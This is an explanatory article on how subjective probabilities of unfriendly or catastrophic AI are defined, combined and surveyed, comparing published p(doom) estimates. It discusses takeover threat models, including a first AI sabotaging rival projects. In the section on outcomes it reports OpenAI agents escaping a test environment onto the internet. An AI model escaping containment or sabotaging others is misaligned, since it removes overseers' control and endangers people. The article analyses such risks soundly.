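# Subjective probabilities that an AI project builds unfriendly AI first, and how they are justified

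## Friendly and unfriendly AI, and what a subjective probability is

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, some of the most disputed subjective probabilities concern which project will build a very capable AI first, and whether that AI will be friendly or unfriendly to human interests. A project here means any company, institute or state programme that tries to build such an AI. These probabilities can't be calculated from past cases, but researchers, company heads and forecasters still put numbers on them. Since at least 2010, critics have asked what such numbers mean and whether anything supports them.

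A recent example comes from Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. He then put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He added that these figures were his subjective beliefs, and that he did not claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

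A factory manager who gives a light bulb a 4% chance of being faulty has probably counted how many earlier bulbs were faulty. Christiano can't have reached his 4% this way, because he has no set of comparable years in which to count losses of control. His figure has to be interpreted differently, and philosophers and mathematicians worked out a way to do so in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Why it was thought to matter who comes first

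Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the word "friendly" to the subject around 2001. He is a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In his technical sense, a friendly AI is a very capable system whose actions turn out well for humanity. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals conflict with human interests, whether or not anyone intended it. It need not be malicious. A system whose goal is to make as much as possible of some harmless product, and that is far better than people at acquiring energy and raw materials, would compete with people for both.

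Yudkowsky's institute held that the first very capable system would probably determine the outcome for all later ones. It reasoned that AI research is mental work, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, could do it. A better AI would be better at AI research and would make a still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 and named it an intelligence explosion. A project that enters the feedback slightly before its rivals may be far ahead by the time they enter it. Its system could then stop the others by sabotage, by buying up the hardware, or by political means that people have not thought of. A friendly system would have a reason to do so because a later rival might be unfriendly, and an unfriendly system because a later rival might get in its way.

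The strength of this argument depends on the length of the lead and the speed of the feedback. Suppose that every project's capability, however measured, follows the same curve and doubles at a steady rate once the feedback starts. The ratio of the leader's capability to the runner-up's is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a six-month lead and a doubling every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. With a doubling every year, the ratio is about 1.4, which is hardly enough to shut everyone else down. Copying, theft and publication all shorten the lead. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to spread over many firms that buy from and imitate one another, and in such a world it matters little which system came first. So anyone who finds the probability of "unfriendly AI first" especially important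 has already taken a view on the lead and the feedback speed, often without saying so.

The Singularity Institute concluded that somebody had to build a friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. Supporters and critics then argued about how likely this was, and how likely the institute itself was to do it.

### Frequencies, models and degrees of belief

People use "probability" to mean a frequency, the output of a tested model, or a degree of belief. Much of the disagreement over AI estimates comes from listeners assuming a different meaning from the one the speaker intended.

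A frequency is the share of actual cases in which something happens, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. Anyone can count it, but Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the problems with treating probability as nothing more than frequency. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who identified probability with the frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. *Probability interpretations*, a page of the online reference work Arbital, uses the example of the chance, as of June 2016, that Hillary Clinton would win that year's US presidential election. A strict frequentist cannot formally say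 anything about that chance. The first AGI is also a single case, because only one system can be first. One can look for a wider class of similar events, such as earlier races to build a dangerous technology, but somebody then has to judge how similar they are.

A tested model can justify a probability for a single event. Physicists put the probability that a given radium atom decays within a year at roughly 0.0004, because the law behind that figure has matched the decay of enormous numbers of other atoms. Weather forecasts work in a similar way, with a less exact law and a long record of forecasts to check it against. A model of AI risk can also have equations and parameters and produce a percentage, but it has no such record. Until outcomes have tested the equations, the percentage is only as good as its author's beliefs about the inputs, so even a precise percentage is a degree of belief.

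A degree of belief belongs to a person, so two people can have different ones about the same claim without either having miscounted anything. Frequencies and models can still guide belief. When the chance of an event is known, a reasonable degree of belief matches it. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair, and knows nothing else relevant to the next toss, ought to believe in heads to degree one half. Christiano's figures, and nearly all the others in this debate, concern a claim for which nobody knows the chance.

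### Belief as a betting rate

Frank Ramsey, in England in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in Italy soon afterwards, found a way to turn a belief such as "I rather doubt it" into a number. A person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The person must be willing to do both because a buyer wants to name a low price and a seller a high one, so only someone who might end up on either side has a reason to name the fair price. On this reading, Christiano's 4% is a price of four cents, or odds of 24 to 1 against.

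The definition has problems if taken literally. A person who bets a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of the bet. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey pointed out that if the sums are kept small to avoid such problems, people may not bother to think. A bettor may also name a false price to exploit someone else. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

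Ramsey had a more thorough remedy, which was to start from preferences and leave money out. Let u stand for how strongly a person wants an outcome. Suppose the person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if some claim X is true and C if it is false. Then the degree of belief in X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

Suppose a person values B at 100 and C at 0, and is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 4 and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if it is not. Their degree of belief in X is then 0.04. In principle, we can infer such a number from any choice under uncertainty, including a foundation's choice between two grants or a researcher's choice between two jobs.

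The philosopher Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure belief, despite his reputation for having reduced belief to betting behaviour. On this reading, a person's opinion exists before the bet, and the bet can measure it inaccurately. De Finetti came to distrust betting as a measure because people have a motive to hide what they think from whoever is betting against them. In his later work he preferred to ask people for a probability and penalise them according to its distance from the truth.

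### Coherence

Bets can also test whether a person's degrees of belief are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which someone believes both a claim and its denial to degree 0.51. Suppose the claim is that the first AGI will be friendly. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the AGI is friendly, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will win, so the person spends $1.02 to get back $1 and loses two cents either way.

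A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. Beliefs that look more reasonable can also lead to one. Someone might give project A a 30% chance of being first to build an unfriendly system and project B the same chance, but put the chance that one or the other is first at 50%. A bookmaker can then buy the combined ticket from this person for 50 cents and sell them the two separate tickets for 60 cents in total. If either project is first, the payouts cancel, and if neither is, there are no payouts, so the bookmaker keeps ten cents in every case.

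Beliefs are coherent if they obey the rules of probability: none is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. Ramsey saw that anyone who breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book. Later work proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who keeps them. The risk of losing money may still seem a strange reason for believing anything. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't involve money. It scores a set of beliefs by its distance from the truth, for instance by adding up the squares of the errors. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true. Believing each with probability 0.51 scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002, whichever is true, while believing each with probability 0.5 scores 0.5000, so the coherent pair is always closer to the truth. Joyce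 proved that, for a wide class of ways of measuring distance, every incoherent set of beliefs is farther from the truth than some coherent set in every possible world.

### When the winner cannot collect

Bets on human extinction have a flaw of their own, which is that nobody could spend the winnings. Hájek tells of a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, made a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A ticket that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to its holder, so someone who thinks extinction very likely will offer no more for it than someone who thinks it absurd. The opposite ticket, which pays a dollar if humanity still exists on an agreed date, fails too. It loses only if the money would have been useless anyway, so apart from the value of spending the money sooner, optimists and pessimists alike should pay nearly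 the full dollar. The resulting prices, about 0 and about 1, are coherent but contain no information about what anybody believes.

The parties can reverse the usual order of payment. The doubter pays $100 now, and the worrier pays back $200 on an agreed date if anyone is alive to receive it. If a dollar is worth the same to the worrier now and later, this is a good deal for the worrier only if they put the probability of extinction above 50%. But the bet is also a loan, so a worrier who is short of cash might accept it even if they think extinction is far less likely than that, and a doubter might refuse it because they expect, for reasons unrelated to AI, never to get the $200.

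For de Finetti, the problem would have been more basic than the choice of contract. According to Berkovitz, he gave probabilities only to events that somebody could verify, because if a bet is never settled, nobody loses it, and coherent beliefs no longer differ from incoherent ones. People can verify that extinction has not happened by a given year, but not that it has. De Finetti never specified what verification requires, and he allowed for highly theoretical or idealised kinds, so his principle doesn't plainly exclude a claim about extinction. But such a claim is a poor fit for a theory that deals mainly with bets that get settled.

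His early work offers a method that involves no stakes, so it avoids the problem of collecting on a bet. In 1937 he started with comparisons, judging one thing more probable than another or equally probable, and derived numbers from them. If an urn holds a hundred balls, four of them red, someone who finds a loss of control within the year about as likely as drawing a red ball has a degree of belief of about 4%. The method requires fine comparisons between very different things, and people may not have opinions that precise, but it does give the number a meaning. Bets on many other AI questions, such as whether project A announces an AGI before project B does or whether an AI system causes some specified disaster short of extinction, don't have the problem of collecting, because people will still be there to settle them.

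### What coherence leaves open

Coherence rules out combinations of beliefs, but almost never a single belief. For example, the probability that project A is first with an unfriendly AI can't be higher than the probability that project A is first at all, and the risk over three years can't be lower than the risk over the first year. Christiano's figures meet the second requirement. These requirements are worth imposing because psychologists have found that people often break the rules of probability, and badly. But people with very different estimates can each be coherent. In 2026, the Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that people in the AI world had put the risk of extermination by AI at 0.1%, 10% and even 100%. Each of these estimates can be part of a coherent set of beliefs, as long as the probabilities that extermination will and won't happen add up to 100%.

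Hájek calls the theory permissive for this reason, and remarks that it allows states of mind we would normally call crazy. Berkovitz objects that de Finetti never meant "anything goes", and that he wanted probabilities to come from rigorous inductive reasoning on all the available information, with coherence as only a small part of what makes them good. This is persuasive as a correction to the history, but the practical difficulty largely remains, because there is a mechanical test for whether probabilities follow the rules and none for whether the inductive reasoning behind them is rigorous. Some philosophers hold that a given body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief in each claim, and others that it permits many, but neither group has a procedure for determining whether Christiano's 4% was right.

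### Dividing up the outcomes

A probability often depends on a supposition. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The conditional probability that a fair die shows a 1, given that it shows an odd number, is one sixth divided by one half, or one third. In betting terms, a conditional probability is the fair price of a ticket that is refunded if the condition is not met. A ticket on "unfriendly, given that project A is first" pays a dollar if A is first and its system is unfriendly, pays nothing if A is first and its system is friendly, and refunds its price if A is not first.

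Applying this to the AI race requires a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The following numbers are invented, only to show how the calculation works. They concern the first AGI and a deadline at the end of 2035.

| Who builds the first AGI | Friendly | Unfriendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Project B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Any other project | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
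| Nobody by the deadline | | | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The table has a row for other projects because the list must be complete, and a forecaster who thinks only of famous companies will tend to leave it out. In the columns, any AI that falls short of friendly counts as unfriendly. This includes an AI that faithfully serves a cruel owner, which does what its maker wanted but has goals that conflict with most people's interests. The forecaster also needs a rule for ties between two projects.

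Dividing along a row gives the conditional probabilities. If project A is first, its system is unfriendly with probability 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. For B the figure is 0.5 and for the others 0.7. In practice people usually go the other way, and judge first how likely each project is to win and how likely each would be to produce an unfriendly system if it did. The law of total probability puts the judgements together. Write U for "the first AGI arrives by the deadline and is unfriendly" and F for "this project is first by the deadline"; then P(U) is the sum, over all the projects, of P(U | F) × P(F):

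0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.23.

The sum shows why a safety-minded group might want to join a race it thinks is dangerous. Suppose project A, the most careful, quits. If its 0.30 is split among B and the others in proportion to their current chances, B has 0.40 and the others 0.20, and the probability of an unfriendly first AGI rises from 0.23 to 0.34. If A's departure instead slows the whole field, so that its 0.30 moves to the row in which nobody succeeds by the deadline, the probability falls to 0.17. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether A should quit, because the table doesn't show where A's 0.30 would go.

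Several numbers in the table could be called "the risk of unfriendly AI". The probability that project A builds the first AGI and that it is unfriendly is 0.06. The probability that anyone does so by the deadline is 0.23. If somebody builds an AGI by then, the probability that the first one is unfriendly is 0.23 / 0.60, or about 0.38. If the first AGI is unfriendly, the probability that A built it is 0.06 / 0.23, or about 0.26, which is easy to confuse with 0.2, the probability that the first AGI is unfriendly if A builds it. These beliefs are consistent, so a person who holds all of them could truthfully tell one interviewer that the risk is 6% and another that it is 38%.

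## What the stated estimates are estimates of

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

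Journalists soon listed other people's estimates beside Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25%. The figures are not all for the same event, so they don't rank these people by how worried they are. Hinton's was for human extinction, while Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. Only Hubinger's estimate came with a date. Amodei could consistently give 25% to his event and 2% to Hubinger's.

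These figures are informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom". L'Express, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Doom has no agreed definition. An estimate has a definite meaning only if its author specifies the outcome, its cause, the date by which it happens, what people do to prevent it, and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds AGI. Few published estimates specify all five.

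### The outcome

Christiano ran into this problem when people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. In April 2023 he published a short post, *My views on “doom”* (reproduced on the Longterm Wiki), to answer several versions of the question separately. He distinguished dying from having a bad future. One kind of bad future is an AI takeover, in which AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Humans might survive a takeover, and Christiano allowed that the result might not be terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its own future.

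*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out Christiano's figures and their components. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that the first AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
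| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The rows overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The 11% is part of both the 22% and the 20%, so the probability of a takeover or mass death is 31%, not 42%. Christiano describes the 9% slightly inconsistently, as the chance that most humans die in the second row and as the chance of extinction when he reuses it in the third.

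A month before the post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed the estimates of people who worry about AI. It placed Christiano at 10% to 20%, between the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. Christiano's 46% would have put him above Lifland. Holden Karnofsky's entry came with a warning that it answered only "a somewhat related question".

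The 22% estimate of takeover risk includes a 7% chance that the AI people build doesn't take over but a successor does. So even a perfect estimate of takeover risk would not give the probability that the first very capable AI is unfriendly. A first AGI could also have goals that conflict with human interests but be too weak, or too well guarded, to take over.

Christiano's 2026 estimate of 4% for one year and 15% for three concerns a loss of control that is catastrophic and irreversible. Without those two adjectives, "loss of control" is looser than "takeover" and arguably describes something that had already happened. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* describes OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment earlier in 2026 and were loose on the open internet for several days, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the words.

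Permanent disempowerment is another outcome that people can survive. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. They class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic, while a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove would be existential even if it killed far fewer people.

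### The cause

Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, and the AI may work as designed. In misalignment, the AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. Systemic risks come from many AI systems acting within an economy or political order, even if no single system misbehaves.

A forecaster who says "AI kills everyone" usually doesn't say which causes count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes, people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and Hubinger doesn't distinguish between them in his one-line estimate. Christiano's 9% largely covers causes other than misalignment, such as war, terrorism and other disasters that AI might bring on by speeding up change. Though he doubted the distinction would comfort the people dying, he said he wouldn't call such a death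 "from AI".

A project that makes its own system friendly directly addresses only misalignment in that system. It might also reduce other risks, for example if its AI helps defend against engineered diseases, but that requires a further argument. Someone who uses a total p(doom) to show how much good a friendly-AI project could do is counting risks that the project may not reduce.

### The date, and whether AGI has to arrive

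A dated estimate at least lets us ask how the risk changes within the period. If Christiano's 4% for the first year held in each of the next two, the three-year risk would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. He gave 15%, so he expects the annual risk to rise. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, his figures imply a risk of (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 11.5%, over the following two years, which is nearly 6% a year. He gave no ten-year figure to compare with Hubinger's, and his estimates imply only that it would be at least 15%.

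Other estimates cover a period that begins when a particular kind of AI appears. Two of Christiano's 2023 figures cover the ten years after powerful AI is built. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in October 2026 its 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. These estimates are conditional probabilities. If the outcome can't happen without AGI, the same person's probability that it happens by a given calendar date should be lower, because AGI may not arrive in time.

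Readers can easily miss the condition attached to an estimate. Futurism's *AI Caramba* quotes Christiano as putting the chance of doom at up to 50/50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". A reader who misses that condition will take his figure as the overall chance of doom, which someone who thinks human-level AI may never be built would have no reason to accept.

### What people do about it

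Forecasters also differ on how hard they expect companies and governments to try to prevent an AI takeover. Christiano's 2023 figures included the efforts he thought people would make. When readers asked him about a world without those efforts, he put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50%, compared with 15% in his table. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, because a company might fix part of the problem just to sell a product that works.

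Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, has given estimates under very different policy assumptions. In a late July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he says that AI systems turning on us is "more likely than not under current conditions". His group has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would verify each other's restraint and delay building AI far beyond human ability until 2040. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the two countries carried out the plan. His group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

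Kokotajlo's best-known estimate is 70%. If that is his overall probability of the same catastrophe, the law of total probability gives his estimate for a world without Plan A. With a 5% chance of the plan, it is (0.70 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95, or about 73%. With a 20% chance, it is about 84%. A quoted "Kokotajlo estimate" could then accurately be 15%, 70% or 84%, depending on what one assumes two governments will do. A critic who finds 70% absurd may disagree with him about politics rather than AI.

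Some survey estimates are conditional on an assumption stated in the question. In March 2026 Greg Kestin of Harvard and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The median answer was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band after it. Someone who expects strict regulation could choose one of those bands and still think that extinction or permanent disempowerment is unlikely.

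### Which figures can be compared

The table leaves blank whatever the person or survey didn't specify. Where an estimate has two or three dates, the probabilities follow in the same order.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | Expected countermeasures | 4%; 15% |
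| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | | Expected countermeasures | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | | Above 10% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Things go "horribly wrong" | | | 70% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | | | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience of Kestin and Soares, before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | | Companies largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band |
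| Forecasting panel, experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | | Medians 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Forecasting panel, superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | | Medians 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Humans extinct, from any cause | Five years after AGI | AGI exists | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks the same questions of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Insider.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Bloomberg, reports the panel's results from late spring 2026. When the institute told respondents to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled.

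Hardly any two rows concern the same event, but some can still be compared because one event implies another. If AI kills everybody by 2036, it will have killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is the panel's 2050 event. Hubinger's estimate for the first event therefore implies a probability of more than 10% for the second, to which the median expert gave 2% and the median superforecaster 0.88%. Differences in definition don't explain this gap, which is at least a factor of five.

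Hubinger also disagrees with the forecasters on Metaculus, though the comparison needs more assumptions. Their median date for the first general AI is November 2030, and five years after that is close to the end of Hubinger's decade. If AI has to reach AGI before it can kill everyone, then his probability given AGI is at least as high as his overall one, so it is above 10%. Theirs is 1%, even though it includes extinction from causes other than AI. The estimates could be consistent if he expects the deaths to come more than five years after AGI. The Metaculus question also has the same flaw as a bet on extinction, so it is hard to know how much effort forecasters put into their answers.

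Christiano's 15% and the experts' 0.3% are further apart but harder to compare, because his figure is for an irreversible loss of control, which people could survive or die of years later. In 2023 he thought that most humans would die in about half of takeovers. If that proportion held for his new figure and the deaths came quickly, his probability that most people die by 2029 would be about 7%. That would be more than twenty times the experts' figure for a smaller disaster by 2030, but both assumptions are guesses about what he thinks.

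Christiano's earlier estimate of 22% had no deadline, while his later 15% covers a period ending in 2029, so the two figures alone don't show whether his estimate rose or fell. The two 5% medians, from the 2023 survey and from the panel's experts for 2100, don't show agreement either, because they are for different outcomes. People could lose all power without mass deaths, and a tenth of humanity could die without the rest losing power for good.

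### How retelling changes a number

Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports this correctly in the body, but its summary says that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which leaves a little over four years at most, to the end of 2030. If the risk were the same every year, the shorter period would raise it from about 1% a year to about 2.4%. The mix-up probably comes from Coxon, who wrote "by the end of the decade" but gave no probability. He said only that AI "could" kill everyone and that its builders believed this.

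The estimate was later attributed to Coxon instead of Hubinger. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) credits the ten-year warning to Coxon, and L'Express reports that he was convinced the probability was 10% within ten years, omitting the original "more than". Hubinger works on alignment and still had his post. Coxon said he had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which is different work from estimating whether models will turn against people.

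Sources attach Kokotajlo's 70% to different outcomes as well as different dates. The page for The Diary Of CEO's July podcast episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), attaches it to AI "going horribly wrong" in the title, human extinction in the introduction, and "catastrophe" in the list of topics. An AI-generated article from March, gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026), gives 70% for extinction by 2029 in its headline, but within about five years, or by about 2031, in its text.

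According to Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, Kokotajlo said in the July episode that the 70% covered a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that extinction was only one possibility within it. This account is second-hand, since Hamamoto worked from a transcript and writes for a company that sells AI services. But it is also the cautious reading, because if the chance of things going horribly wrong is 70%, the chance of extinction could be anything up to 70%.

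### How the wording of a survey changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 survey in the table. It had 2,778 respondents and is the best-known survey of AI researchers on these questions. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 people answered this version, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean answer 16.2%.

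Grace and her colleagues asked 661 other respondents about the same outcome, but only where it came about because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. These are higher than the figures for the broader question, but they should be lower, because AI could also cause such a disaster in other ways. The group's 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual need have been inconsistent. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it, and the narrower question adds detail by saying how the disaster happens.

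A third version added "within the next 100 years", for which 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the date. The survey results don't show which, because no respondent answered both questions.

The 2022 survey also had a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as the worst answer. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that 48% of the 738 respondents gave this at least a 10% chance. Since that is fewer than half, the median was below 10%. Both figures describe the same answers, but a campaigner and a sceptic would probably cite different ones. The wording is a problem here too, because "e.g." leaves each respondent to decide what else is as bad as extinction.

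The answer options on a form can also affect the estimates people give. A form with a dozen options below 10% and two above 90% can lead respondents to think that low answers are normal.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. The results could be well off if the people who answered differed from those who didn't. For example, if 30% of those invited would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the respondents. The bias could equally run the other way if worried researchers had grown tired of the question or unworried ones were keen to answer it. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and not mentioning extinction in the invitation, but we still don't know what the other 85% think.

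The Harvard audience was much more clearly self-selected. About 180 people came to hear a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. Before the talk, their median estimate was roughly ten times that of the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to self-selection, the different population, the added assumption about unimpeded companies, the use of bands, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The rise in estimates during the evening is better evidence because it compares the same people's answers to the same question, but they had just listened to one side's leading advocate and may have felt some pressure to agree. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates,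 and two lowered them.

Named individuals are the most self-selected group. People who think the subject is silly rarely publish a probability for it, and people who find it frightening often go to work on it. There may also be a downward bias. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their words for the press. If he's right, company leaders' public estimates are lower than what they believe.

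### Why the mean is three times the median

A few high answers can produce a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the same set of answers. If ten respondents answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 80 percent, for example, they would have exactly that median and mean. The three highest answers make up 135 of the 162 total points. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median wouldn't change. The Harvard audience's mean of 50.5% was close to its median, which was in the band around 50%, because its answers were spread more evenly on both sides.

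Whether to quote the median or the mean depends on the question. The median describes the respondent in the middle, so "the typical researcher says 5%" is a fair summary of the 2023 survey. The mean, 16%, is better for someone who has no idea which researcher to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right. If probability is read as a betting rate, that person should consider 16 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Because a worried minority strongly affects the mean, they should also want to know whether that minority has better reasons than the other respondents or just stronger feelings.

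Medians can also break the rules of probability even when every respondent's estimates follow them. Suppose three people divide the risk of catastrophe between misuse and misalignment. The first gives 0% to misuse and 10% to misalignment, the second gives 10% and 0%, and the third gives 1% to each. The medians for misuse and misalignment are both 1%, but the median for the total is 10%. The means of the parts, by contrast, always add up to the mean of the total. Combining survey medians for the separate parts of a probability can therefore give an answer that no respondent would accept.

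## Breaking the probability into factors

In the invented table of projects, the 0.06 chance that project A is first with an unfriendly system is the product of two factors, 0.30 and 0.2. The chain rule extends this to any number of claims. For three it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so nobody disputes it. But anyone who uses it must judge each factor assuming all the earlier claims are true, which is easy to forget.

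Forecasters break a claim into factors because the smaller questions can be easier to think about, and because two people with very different totals can then look for the factor they disagree on. Breaking up the claim adds no evidence, though. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, asked the Singularity Institute for its probabilities. One reader replied that the factors in such a calculation are still intuitive guesses, each to the nearest factor of ten.

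### The one-in-a-billion estimate

In 2010 a pure mathematician who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose told Yudkowsky that his chance of playing a critical role in a successful friendly AI project was below one in a billion. Part of the argument that followed took place in the comments on the mathematician's post *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010).

He was pessimistic because he thought that people without academic training hardly ever make major discoveries in mathematics or science any more, and because the AI researchers he had talked to considered AGI far out of reach. He compared the situation to an imaginary institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians didn't prove until the 1990s. Its members would have had very little chance of playing a decisive part. These reasons support a low probability, but not the specific figure of one in a billion.

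One reader asked which event the one-in-a-billion probability referred to. Under one interpretation, the probability was 1, because Yudkowsky was already the institute's main researcher. The reader suggested three factors: the chance that anyone ever creates a friendly AI, the chance that the institute contributed if someone does, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributed if the institute did. He asked which factor was most responsible for the estimate being so low. If all three were equal, each would be one in a thousand, and it is hard to believe that Yudkowsky had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to his own institute's success.

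Another reader answered with a rough calculation of his own, using factors he considered conservative:

- a 10% chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades;
- a 10% chance that Yudkowsky puts together a team of supergeniuses;
- a 1% chance that such a team builds the friendly kind first, if the world can build AGI at all.

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the critic's upper limit. This reader treated the second factor as independent of the first, but the chain rule requires the probability of assembling the team given that AGI is within reach, when rival employers might want the same people. Even if that competition cut the factor to a tenth of its value, the product would still be 10,000 times the critic's limit.

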